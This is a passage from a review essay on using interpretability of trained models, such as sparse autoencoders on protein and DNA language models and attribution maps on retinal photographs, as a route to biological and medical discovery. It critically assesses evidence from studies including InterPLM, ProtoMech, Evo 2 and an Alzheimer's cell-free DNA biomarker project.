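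*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* makes a related criticism. It argues that researchers have confused knowing which amino acids are likely in a given context with being able to work out how a set of proteins descended from one another.

Inspecting a model that stores many motifs might reveal some that no biologist has described, but it is unlikely to reveal a general theory of folding. Biologists can already find which positions the model links without reading its activations, because the categorical Jacobian uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

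### Matching features to a database

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Each layer represents every amino acid in a protein with 320 activations. The SAEs were trained on 5 million protein sequences to rewrite these activations using a dictionary of 10,240 features per layer.

They then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein entries that marks where binding sites, structural elements and other known parts lie in each sequence. They used 433 of these concepts. For each pairing of a feature with a concept, they calculated an F1 score:

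F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the fraction of the feature's activations that fall on amino acids with the right label. Recall (R) is usually the fraction of labeled amino acids on which the feature activates. A tyrosine recombinase domain is a section of a protein, hundreds of amino acids long, and one feature activated on just two amino acids in every such domain in the test set. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was only 0.011, so its F1 score was about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, which raises the feature's recall and F1 score to 1.

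A feature counted as a match if it scored above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The best layer had 2,548 matching features, and the features covered up to 143 concepts. No layer had more than 46 matching neurons, and these covered only 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, no features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. The shuffled model still produced hundreds of features for individual types of amino acid, which evidently require no learning.

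The scoring is generous because a feature gets credit for a whole domain by activating on a single amino acid inside it, and the score uses whichever of five activation thresholds works best. A match therefore shows where a feature activates, but not what it represents. The recombinase feature could represent the whole enzyme, the reaction it carries out, or a small arrangement of atoms that happens to occur only in that enzyme.

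Across all six layers, Swiss-Prot concepts labeled less than 20% of the features. Some of the rest may represent known biology, because the list of concepts left out any that were rare in the sample. A feature for a rare but well-understood motif would therefore have no label. Simon and Zou tried to describe more of the features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model. For each of 1,200 randomly chosen features, they gave Claude database records for proteins that activated the feature to different degrees. Claude wrote a description, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72. One description identified a coiled structure built from repeats of six amino acids, for which Swiss-Prot had no label.

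Claude's input included each protein's name, family and known functions, so its descriptions draw on what biologists have already recorded. It also predicted activations from the same kind of information. A description could therefore score well by naming the right protein family without identifying what the feature responds to in those proteins.

The share of labeled features also depends on the dictionary size researchers choose. In a separate study, a team spread the information in 480 neurons over 20,000 nodes, according to MIT News. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several features or add features that nobody recognizes, so the share of unlabeled features does not measure how much the model knows that people don't.

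### From a feature to a missing label

Feature 939 in InterPLM activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions in a group of enzymes. Simon and Zou found that all but one of the proteins that activated it most strongly had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The exception, B2GFH1, had a very similar region around the activated position. The usual scoring counts this activation as a false positive, but the database could be missing a label.

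To find out, Simon and Zou looked the protein up in InterPro, another database, which recorded a Nudix motif somewhere in it. The feature had therefore revealed a real gap in Swiss-Prot, but biologists already knew about Nudix boxes, and InterPro already listed one in this protein. Simon and Zou found a second gap in the same way, for a type of enzyme domain called peptidase S1.

In a third case, some features activate on enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, at positions next to the sites that bind a sugar compound and magnesium. For most of these proteins, Swiss-Prot describes the function but doesn't mark the binding sites. Simon and Zou used one protein with marked sites to suggest where the sites should be in the others, and noted that the suggestions still need to be validated. The suggested sites could be new facts about individual proteins, though biologists have long made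 similar inferences by lining up the sequences of related proteins.

Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect the model's predictions. Collagen, the main protein in tendons and skin, has glycine at every third position, and three features activate on this repeating pattern. The researchers gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they raised the three features at the visible glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too. Features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers raised them. The pattern is very simple and they tested only a few sequences, but the result shows that these features carry information about the repeat that the model uses.

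Other researchers have since trained SAEs on much bigger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the approach to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, whose representations the program ESMFold uses to predict protein structures.

### Features that predict a measured property

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe their aim as "studying the model to study the biology", which is close to the original idea of microscope AI. They trained SAEs on a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 and built a tool, InterProt, to display the features. The SAEs they used to compare layers had 4,096 features, of which at most 64 could be active for any one amino acid.

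Many features were more specific than the team expected. Some activated only at the start of an alpha helix, a common spiral shape in proteins, and others only when the helix was buried inside the protein or met a length requirement. The team did not find one general feature for the alpha helix.

A large group of features responded mainly to a single protein family. One activated strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of bacterial enzymes, but only weakly on similar structures in other proteins. Adams and colleagues called a feature family-specific if its activations could predict, with an F1 score above 0.7, whether a protein belonged to a particular family. Family-specific features were most common in the early-to-middle layers. They fit the view of Zhang and colleagues that the model stores patterns from related proteins, because a model that worked mainly from physics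 would be unlikely to respond so differently to similar helices.

Adams and colleagues recognized that matching features to known concepts could cause researchers to overlook new ones. They therefore used linear probes to predict measured properties of proteins from SAE features. The weights of a probe on ordinary activations are hard to interpret, but a probe on SAE features shows which features matter most to the prediction, and researchers can then look at the proteins that activate them. The probes on features predicted the properties about as well as probes on the original activations.

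One probe predicted where in the cell a protein ends up. Proteins headed for the nucleus often carry a signal made of two clusters of positively charged amino acids, separated by about 10 to 12 others. One of the features that the probe weighted most heavily for the nucleus activated on both clusters, even though the length of the gap varied. The training labels gave only each protein's location. Adams and colleagues argue that if biologists hadn't already known about these signals, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis to test.

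This is the best reason in the protein work to think that the method could find something new. It also shows how a biologist would test such a feature. They would notice that a predictive feature activates on the same pattern in many proteins, then delete the pattern from one of them to see whether the protein still reaches the nucleus.

The predictive features in the other probes were often less interesting. In an early layer, the top feature for predicting a helix detected proline, an amino acid that tends to appear at the ends of helices because it disrupts them. The top feature for predicting floppy, unstructured regions detected the start of the chain, where many proteins are floppy. The probes for heat resistance relied mostly on how much of each amino acid a protein contained, such as whether it was low in glutamine. These correlations are real, but they don't explain how a helix forms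 or why a protein survives heating.

Adams and colleagues also tried to predict whether hamster cells can produce a given human protein, which matters for making drugs. The feature that best predicted failure detected a site that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. The team suggested that proteins with this site might disrupt the hamster cells' metabolism, but didn't test this.

Adams and colleagues could not explain some of the predictive features. One helps predict that a protein will end up in a membrane, and it activates mainly on long runs of alanine, whose function there is unclear. The feature might reflect a bias in the training data or a flaw in the SAE or in ESM-2. They also raise the possibility that it corresponds to an undiscovered biological mechanism.

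### Tracing how features combine

An SAE describes what one layer's activations contain, but not how the model gets from one layer to the next. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues developed ProtoMech to trace those steps (*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, 2026), and applied it to the same small version of ESM-2 that Simon and Zou had used.

Each layer of ESM-2 has two main parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the protein, and a second block, called an MLP, then transforms the activations at each position separately. ProtoMech replaces the MLPs with a network that computes the same outputs from sparse features. For layer ℓ, the replacement output is

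ŷℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ + bℓ

Here aₖ lists how strongly each feature at layer k is active, and Wₖ→ℓ converts those features into a contribution to layer ℓ. Because every earlier layer contributes, a feature from layer 1 can affect layer 5 directly. Researchers can then look for a circuit, a small set of features that together produce a particular behavior.

Tsui and colleagues ranked the features by attribution and added them in small batches until the circuit reached at least 70% of ESM-2's performance or matched the full set of features. They used two kinds of task. One was deciding whether a protein belonged to a given family, which a classifier did from the model's final MLP output. The other was predicting how well mutated versions of a protein would work, using data from 12 sets of laboratory experiments.

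| Task and measure | Original ESM-2 | All ProtoMech features | Circuit only | Average features in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 150 |
| Effects of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 167 |

The full set of features recovered 89% of the original performance on protein families and 82% on mutations. The circuits used less than 1% of the features and recovered 79% and 74%, respectively. The circuits' scores partly reflect the rule for when to stop adding features, but the small number of features needed is still striking.

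ProtoMech explains only part of ESM-2, because Tsui and colleagues kept the outputs of the original model's attention blocks. When they tried to reproduce the whole computation with ProtoMech, errors built up from layer to layer and performance fell substantially. Only attention combines information from distant amino acids, so the circuits leave unexplained much of how ESM-2 links two positions that touch in the folded protein.

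In 37% of the cases, a circuit predicted the effects of mutations better than ESM-2. The team thinks the sparse features filter out noise. That could make ProtoMech a more useful predictor, but it also means these circuits don't do exactly what ESM-2 does.

The circuits appear to match known biology. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and most have the amino acid sequence HRD at a key point in their active site. In the circuit for kinases, a feature in layer 1 responds to R, the letter for arginine, and feeds a feature in layer 3 that detects the whole HRD motif. In layer 5, one feature marks the site that binds ATP and another marks a loop that holds the ATP in place.

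Tsui and colleagues also followed the effects of individual mutations in GB1, a small piece of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. Earlier laboratory experiments had shown that one mutation makes the protein work better and another makes it work worse, and ProtoMech supplied a possible reason for each. The helpful mutation, which replaces an alanine with the much bulkier tryptophan, switched on an extra feature in ProtoMech that responds to water-repelling amino acids facing the inside of the protein. The team inferred that the new amino acid packs more tightly into the core and makes the protein more stable. The harmful mutation, which removes a tryptophan from the core, switched off or weakened several features.

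To test whether the circuits could help design proteins, the team increased the activity of selected features and let the model choose up to five mutations. For five of seven proteins, the top 10% of designs scored higher than those from a simpler method that treats each layer separately. The scores were predictions from another neural network trained on the earlier laboratory data, so nobody has shown that the new proteins work. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* similarly reports that adjusting SAE features increased the predicted activity of enzymes.

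The AMIR Lab, the Georgia Tech group that built ProtoMech, says it aims to turn AI models into "digital microscopes" for biology. Its later paper, *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to ProGen3, a model that generates new protein sequences.

### Evo 2 and the prophage feature

Genome models apply the same idea to DNA, which has an alphabet of only four letters. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. It predicts each letter from the ones before it instead of filling in blanks.

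Brixi and colleagues used SAEs to look for biological features in Evo 2. Some features matched the boundaries between exons and introns. In animals and plants, the cell cuts the introns out of a gene's RNA and keeps the exons in the final message. Other features matched the places where proteins attach to DNA to control genes, or structural elements of the proteins that the DNA encodes. According to ScienceBlog, another feature activates on spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep after an infection.

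Evo 2 learned to represent all of this from training data that contained no labels for it, which is impressive. But these are rediscoveries, and biologists could recognize the features only because they had already described what the features represent.

Another feature, 19,746, corresponds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Most programs that search for prophages look for similarities to known viral genes, and the databases of those genes are biased towards viruses that infect common human pathogens. Prophages are already a known category, but if the feature responds to general properties of viral DNA, it might help biologists find ones that these programs miss.

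Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, independently tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It activated clearly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy throughout or activated in unrelated places. After the team cleaned up the signal, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small classifier that the team trained on Evo 2's activations, using labeled examples, scored 0.680. The best conventional program scored 0.11 higher than the classifier.

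A single feature learned without labels did nearly as well as the classifier, which is a good result for the SAE, but a biologist who only wanted to find prophages would do better with the conventional program. The uneven results show why a few clear examples can't establish what a feature means. If Lindsey and colleagues had looked only at the genomes where the feature worked well, "prophage" would have seemed like a perfect description.

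The team also reviewed by hand all 305 regions that two or more models had flagged as viral but that had no label in the reference data. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and another 92 possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak viral signal, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. One of the strongest candidates, a stretch of about 44,000 DNA letters in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, contains genes for a virus's head and tail.

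These candidates came from comparing the predictions of many models, so they don't show how often a surprising SAE activation would be correct. But they are a useful check on the Nudix example. Simon and Zou wrote that apparent false positives often turn out to be missing labels. Some did in the prophage data, but a review of every case, not just a few chosen ones, found that only about 7% were likely to be real.

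### Why the new features are the hardest to recognize

Each step that helps researchers find meaningful features also steers them towards biology they already know. Before looking at individual features, Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. This was reasonable, since nobody can directly measure how meaningful a feature is. But an SAE that described the same activations using patterns biologists had never seen would have scored worse, and they would have discarded it.

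Naming the features narrows the search again, because a match to Swiss-Prot can only return a concept that Swiss-Prot contains. A language model that reads database records is also likely to describe features in the terms those records use. Tsui and colleagues selected the circuits they published partly because annotations were available for them. They say their ability to label circuits is "bounded by the current state of biological knowledge", and Adams and colleagues make the same point about their own interpretations.

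That knowledge has large gaps. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one of the main databases of short protein motifs contained only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs by experiment takes a lot of work. These gaps make it more likely that protein models have learned motifs nobody has described, but they also leave researchers with little to compare an unfamiliar feature with.

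Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that an unnamed feature is a new mechanism. It might be, but it might also be a known motif too rare to make the list, an artifact of the SAE, or a pattern that reflects which proteins biologists have chosen to sequence. Some of these explanations are fairly easy to check. Researchers can train another SAE to see whether the feature appears again, and look for it in a model with shuffled weights, as Simon and Zou did for their named features. If it still appears in the shuffled model, ESM-2 did not have to learn it.

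Laboratory data can help researchers decide which of the remaining features to study, without naming them first. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features that already had biological labels with existing experimental results. The more positions at which a mutation pushed a feature below its normal level, the more function the protein had lost. Researchers could run the same comparison on unlabeled features, and any that tracked the loss of function equally well would be good candidates for further study.

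*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to a new finding. Nanobodies are small proteins derived from a type of antibody. The researchers looked for SAE features associated with a high melting temperature, which indicates a stable protein. Some of these features activated on parts of the protein that biologists already knew to be stabilizing. Others activated on amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability, though the researchers describe these only as candidates. Experts still had to work out by hand what each feature meant.

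Simon and Zou, Adams and colleagues, and the ProtoMech team did not test any unnamed features in the laboratory. Brixi and colleagues used other predictive models to guide Evo 2 as it generated DNA, and they report experiments confirming that the resulting sequences had the intended pattern of open and closed regions. But this result did not depend on understanding any of Evo 2's features.

A simple first experiment on the alanine feature that Adams and colleagues could not explain would be to take several membrane proteins that activate it strongly, replace their runs of alanine with other amino acids, and see whether the proteins still reach the membrane. If they did not, a biologist would then have to find out whether the cell had been recognizing the alanines or the changes had merely stopped the proteins from folding. Adams and colleagues describe forming and testing hypotheses about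 such features as a key next step.

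## Medicine: signals in blood and in the eye that doctors had not used

Biologists often have nothing to check an unfamiliar protein feature against, but medical data usually come with a label, such as a diagnosis or the patient's sex. If inspecting a model suggests that some quantity matters, researchers can measure it in new patients and see whether it separates the labeled groups, without using the model again. Two teams have done this, one with DNA in blood and the other with photographs of the eye.

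### Alzheimer's disease and fragments of DNA

Blood contains cell-free DNA, short pieces of DNA from dying cells. Some pieces carry methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so it can suggest whether a fragment came from the brain or the immune system. A fragment's length is also informative. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools that protect it from DNA-cutting enzymes. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool, and another protein holds about 20 more in place. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that this is why the most common fragments in blood plasma are about 167 letters long.

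*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a series of foundation models for this kind of data. Prima Mente, a company working on brain disease, trained them on 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a DNA letter or a methyl tag. The largest model has 7 billion parameters.

To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente added a classifier that merges Pleiades' activations for all the fragments from each region of the genome into a single list of numbers. It then merges the lists for all the regions into one list per person and makes a prediction from that. The company trained the classifier on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The people with and without the disease were similar in age and sex. The samples yielded more than 30 billion fragments, but the company used only those from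 regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease.

The classifier performed well, but Prima Mente did not know which signals it used or which of thousands of candidates to study in the laboratory. Prima Mente turned to Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. The two companies published the results in January 2026 in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

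#### From nine features to eleven measurements

Linear probes on Pleiades' last layer recovered methylation and fragment length accurately, but recovered a fragment's position in the genome less accurately. To find out which information the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied attribution to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

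The disease classifier relied heavily on length, which is more interesting than finding length in the activations. Length is just the number of letters in the input, so it is one of the easiest things for a model like this to represent.

The researchers also reduced the activations to three dimensions and found that fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. They measured how sharply the curve bends, because they thought Pleiades might represent some lengths more precisely than others, and found that certain lengths stood out, including 167 letters. The write-up is inconsistent about the bending, which is lowest near 167 in one passage but peaks at 147 and 167 in another.

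They then tested whether a much simpler model could detect Alzheimer's from fragment length alone. They calculated seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a spool, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidates.

Laboratories may process blood differently, so Goodfire replaced each value with its rank among the regions in the same person. Suppose the average fragment lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 letters. If one laboratory's procedure shortens every fragment by 5 letters, the averages become 155, 160 and 165, but their ranks stay the same. Ranking can't correct for a procedure that affects some regions more than others.

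With so few patients, many of the 2,478 measures would predict the diagnosis by luck. The team therefore drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept only measures that proved useful in at least 90 of them. Eleven survived, and went into a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

Here p is the estimated probability of Alzheimer's, each x is one of the eleven ranks, and b and the weights w are fitted to the training group. A person can read this whole model in a minute, unlike a model with 7 billion parameters.

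Goodfire calls this step distillation, which usually means training a small model to imitate a large one, as Schut and colleagues did with their student chess networks. But Goodfire appears to have trained the regression on the patients' diagnoses, not on Pleiades' predictions. It took the idea of using length, and some of the size ranges, from Pleiades. A good score would therefore show that length predicts the diagnosis, but not that Pleiades computes anything like these eleven measures.

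#### The test on 25 people

The team tested the regression on 25 people from a separate group, OPTIMA, who differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. It reported the results as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

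| Measures used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

These numbers are based on very few people. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, for example, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean ranking about 122 of them correctly. The interval would run from about 87 correctly ranked pairs to 148. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would make 13 more pairs wrong and lower the AUROC by 0.08.

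Length looks much better than methylation, but the intervals overlap considerably. Their widths imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13. If the two scores were independent, the gap of 0.23 would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. A direct comparison on the same 25 people might be more precise, but Goodfire reports only the separate intervals. The improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 is even smaller.

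The test also doesn't rule out methylation as a signal. Goodfire used simple summaries, such as each region's average methylation rate, and a more sophisticated method might do better. Hill, Pollard and colleagues are pursuing a test that identifies fragments of cell-free DNA from neurons (*Native Methylation Sequencing for Detection and Monitoring of Alzheimer's Disease*).

The final classifier scored 0.51, no better than chance, on samples from people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned some quirk of the original 81 samples would probably also score about 0.5 on new data. The OPTIMA result is evidence against such a quirk, but not strong evidence, because its interval starts at 0.56, close to chance.

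The researchers acknowledge that fragment length could be predictive because of how the samples were collected. For example, if patients' blood sat longer before processing than healthy volunteers' blood, the delay alone might make the fragments differ. Testing a second group helps only if its samples don't have the same problem.

#### Is it a new biomarker?

Fragment length was already well known in cancer research, because tumor DNA tends to come in shorter pieces. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* reports differences in stroke too, and *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review, discusses fragment patterns in diseases of aging, including neurodegenerative ones. Goodfire cites the cancer work and makes the narrower claim that nobody had systematically applied the approach to Alzheimer's. That may be true, but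 the phrase "novel class of biomarkers" suggests a bigger discovery. Given the stroke findings, the eleven measures may reflect damaged blood vessels or general ill health, and the Parkinson's test does not rule this out.

Both companies stand to gain from a positive result. Goodfire advertises the project as a customer success story in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, which lists the services it provided. Goodfire says there that the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and promises a publication. The research write-up also mentions validation in larger groups, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference abstract about Pleiades, does not mention Alzheimer's.

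Prima Mente is running a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. The study uses Pleiades itself, so it might succeed without confirming anything about the regression. Outside researchers could test the regression without access to Pleiades, but they would need the eleven measures, their weights, and blood from new patients.

A length test would also have to improve on the tests doctors already have. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a blood test that measures proteins associated with Alzheimer's, for people aged 40 and over with cognitive symptoms (Thompson, 2026, *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40*). GEN reports that Pleiades has a success rate of 89% in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when combined with protein markers. DNA might therefore add useful information,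 but these figures are for the full model, not the eleven measures.

The researchers call their contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning that interpretability helped them decide what to test first. The evidence supports this modest claim better than it supports a new diagnostic test. Inspecting Pleiades led the team to put length, which they had not expected to matter, at the top of their list. However, a scientist familiar with the cancer research could have tried length without inspecting the model, and run the same selection procedure on it. The advantage of inspection would be clearer if it had found a signal that nobody had used in any disease.

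### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Models found a signal in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, that specialists did not know was there. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated a person's age with an average error of about 3.3 years and distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs. Few doctors would need to, but the task is a good test of microscope AI because the labels are reliable and the model can detect something that people can't.

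Poplin and colleagues made maps showing which parts of a photograph mattered to each prediction. Ophthalmologists reviewed maps for 100 photographs without knowing what the model was predicting. When the model was predicting sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the team made the maps with separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the main ones, so the main networks could have been using something else. The maps also didn't show whether the disc mattered because of its size, color or the sharpness of its edge.

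In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) found evidence for a different location without inspecting a network's internals. On photographs from outside the training data, their model identified sex correctly 85.4% of the time for healthy eyes but only 69.4% of the time when disease affected the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision. They concluded that the fovea was important to the model. The two models may have relied on different parts of the eye, or disease may make a photograph harder to classify for other reasons.

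#### From pictures to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used such pictures only as a source of ideas, and tested each idea on eyes the network had never seen.

The team first trained their own network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes. It was much weaker than Poplin and colleagues' model, with an AUROC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, because it had about 1/540 as many training images. They then made attribution maps and used a second technique to alter photographs so that the network's prediction shifted toward male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The team wrote 14 specific hypotheses from these observations, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in males".

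Nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant in a set of 100 new photographs. The researchers tested those nine again on another 400, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five were still significant. The table gives the size of each difference, which is the gap between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
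|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Branches in the vessel network | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
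| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the center | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every difference shrank in the larger set, and some almost disappeared. Such shrinkage is expected when the most impressive results are picked from a small sample, which is why the second test was necessary. The area of the optic disc looked like one of the best markers in the first 100 photographs but failed the second test. Goodfire's study of blood has had only one such test, on 25 people.

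Two of the five confirmed markers, total vessel length and coverage of the upper quarter, are less secure than the rest. The printed significance levels match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the team had stated the direction in advance, but these two markers would not be significant with two-sided tests. The tests also appear to treat every photograph as independent, although the 500 photographs came from only 367 people.

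Even the best marker, the number of nodes in the vessel network, separates the sexes poorly. Men averaged 349 nodes and women 333, but the standard deviation was more than 50 in each group. If the counts follow a bell curve, guessing that the eye with more nodes is the male one in a male-female pair would be right about 58% of the time.

The team didn't show that the network used any of these markers. One could test this by darkening the area around the disc in a photograph and checking whether the network's answer moved toward "male". The markers would differ between the sexes whatever the result. The altered photographs were partly misleading, because they suggested thicker vessels throughout the eye, while vessel coverage of the whole photograph was the same in both sexes. But they led the researchers to other differences that were real.

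#### Teaching people to see it

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the markers to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a male and a female eye side by side and chose the male one. They did 100 trials, took a lesson of about 15 minutes, and then did 100 more. The lesson described the markers in words and pictures and included 50 practice pairs with the correct answers.

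| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance and improved substantially. People finished at about 0.66, close to the network's AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.73, though on different photographs. The scores can be compared because AUROC is also the chance of choosing correctly between a male and a female eye.

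This study is better evidence of learning than the chess study because it involved far more people, who learned named features that anyone can look for. But it also had no control group. Participants could have learned to see the difference from the 50 practice pairs without the description of the markers. A group that practiced with the same feedback but was never told about vessels or brightness would show how much the description helped. Scores dropped after practice, which suggests that feedback mattered. The study did not test whether anyone remembered the lesson weeks later.

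The ophthalmologists gained no advantage from their years of looking at retinas. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job known for requiring long experience. After researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to beginners, the beginners quickly performed as well as professionals. In both cases, finding the feature seems to have been harder than learning to use it.

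#### How much did inspection add?

*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports a similar result, obtained without looking inside a neural network. Researchers measured known properties of the retina, such as the angles of blood vessels and the color around the optic disc, and combined them in a regression. It predicted the sex of young adults with an AUROC of 0.78, slightly better than Delavari and colleagues' network did on a different population. The regression also found higher green and blue intensities in female eyes, which agrees with the network-inspired study's finding of a brighter area around the female disc.

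Delavari and colleagues point out that the human-led study tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the individual differences it found may be false positives. The study also followed from AI's success, because ophthalmologists had little reason to search for sex differences until a model's output showed that such differences existed.

No one has explained most of the signal the best model uses. Poplin and colleagues' AUROC of 0.97 is far above anything people have achieved with named markers. The remaining signal could lie in many tiny differences, or in a few that are hard to see in an attribution map. Applying the same procedure to a model of that strength would test the method better than repeating it on a weak one.

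The most direct follow-up studied diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained two networks to predict patients' sex from retinal photographs. They selected 2,967 photographs so that men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75. In women, the attribution maps highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina that includes the fovea. In men, they highlighted the optic disc and the outer vessels.

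The researchers suggest that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula, and men at greater risk of the advanced form of the disease, in which abnormal new vessels grow. The maps support this only weakly, because they show where the networks found clues to a patient's sex, and those clues may have nothing to do with diabetes. The photographs can't show whether the suggestion is right either, because the team chose men and women whose disease was about equally severe. At this stage in the 2023 study, the researchers wrote down measurable hypotheses and tested them on new eyes. The 2025 study did not include this step, and its researchers call for further research.

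### A variable without a mechanism

Both projects replaced a large network with something a person can measure, but neither explains why the measurement differs between the groups. The retinal researchers don't know why men's vessels branch more. In the blood study, fragments associated with both brain and immune cells contributed to the prediction, and many of the selected measures counted unusually short fragments. Goodfire suggests that cells with disrupted gene regulation may produce these short fragments. Some of the regions lie near genes with plausible links to Alzheimer's, but the researchers haven't shown that the regions control those genes or that the genes affect the fragments.

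A doctor can use a reliable marker for diagnosis without knowing what causes it, and the ophthalmologists improved at their task without any theory of blood vessels. But Prima Mente also hopes to find targets for new drugs, where the cause matters. Short fragments might be a by-product of dying cells, in which case a drug that changed their length would not help the patient.

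## Mathematics and physics: from a trained network to a theorem or a formula

The evidence for a marker found in blood or in the eye remains statistical, however many patients are tested. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a pattern that a network has learned. Physicists can write such a pattern as an equation and use it to predict motions that were not in the network's training data. Some of the best evidence for microscope AI therefore comes from these two fields. But research in physics also shows that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without having learned the law behind them.

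### A theorem about knots

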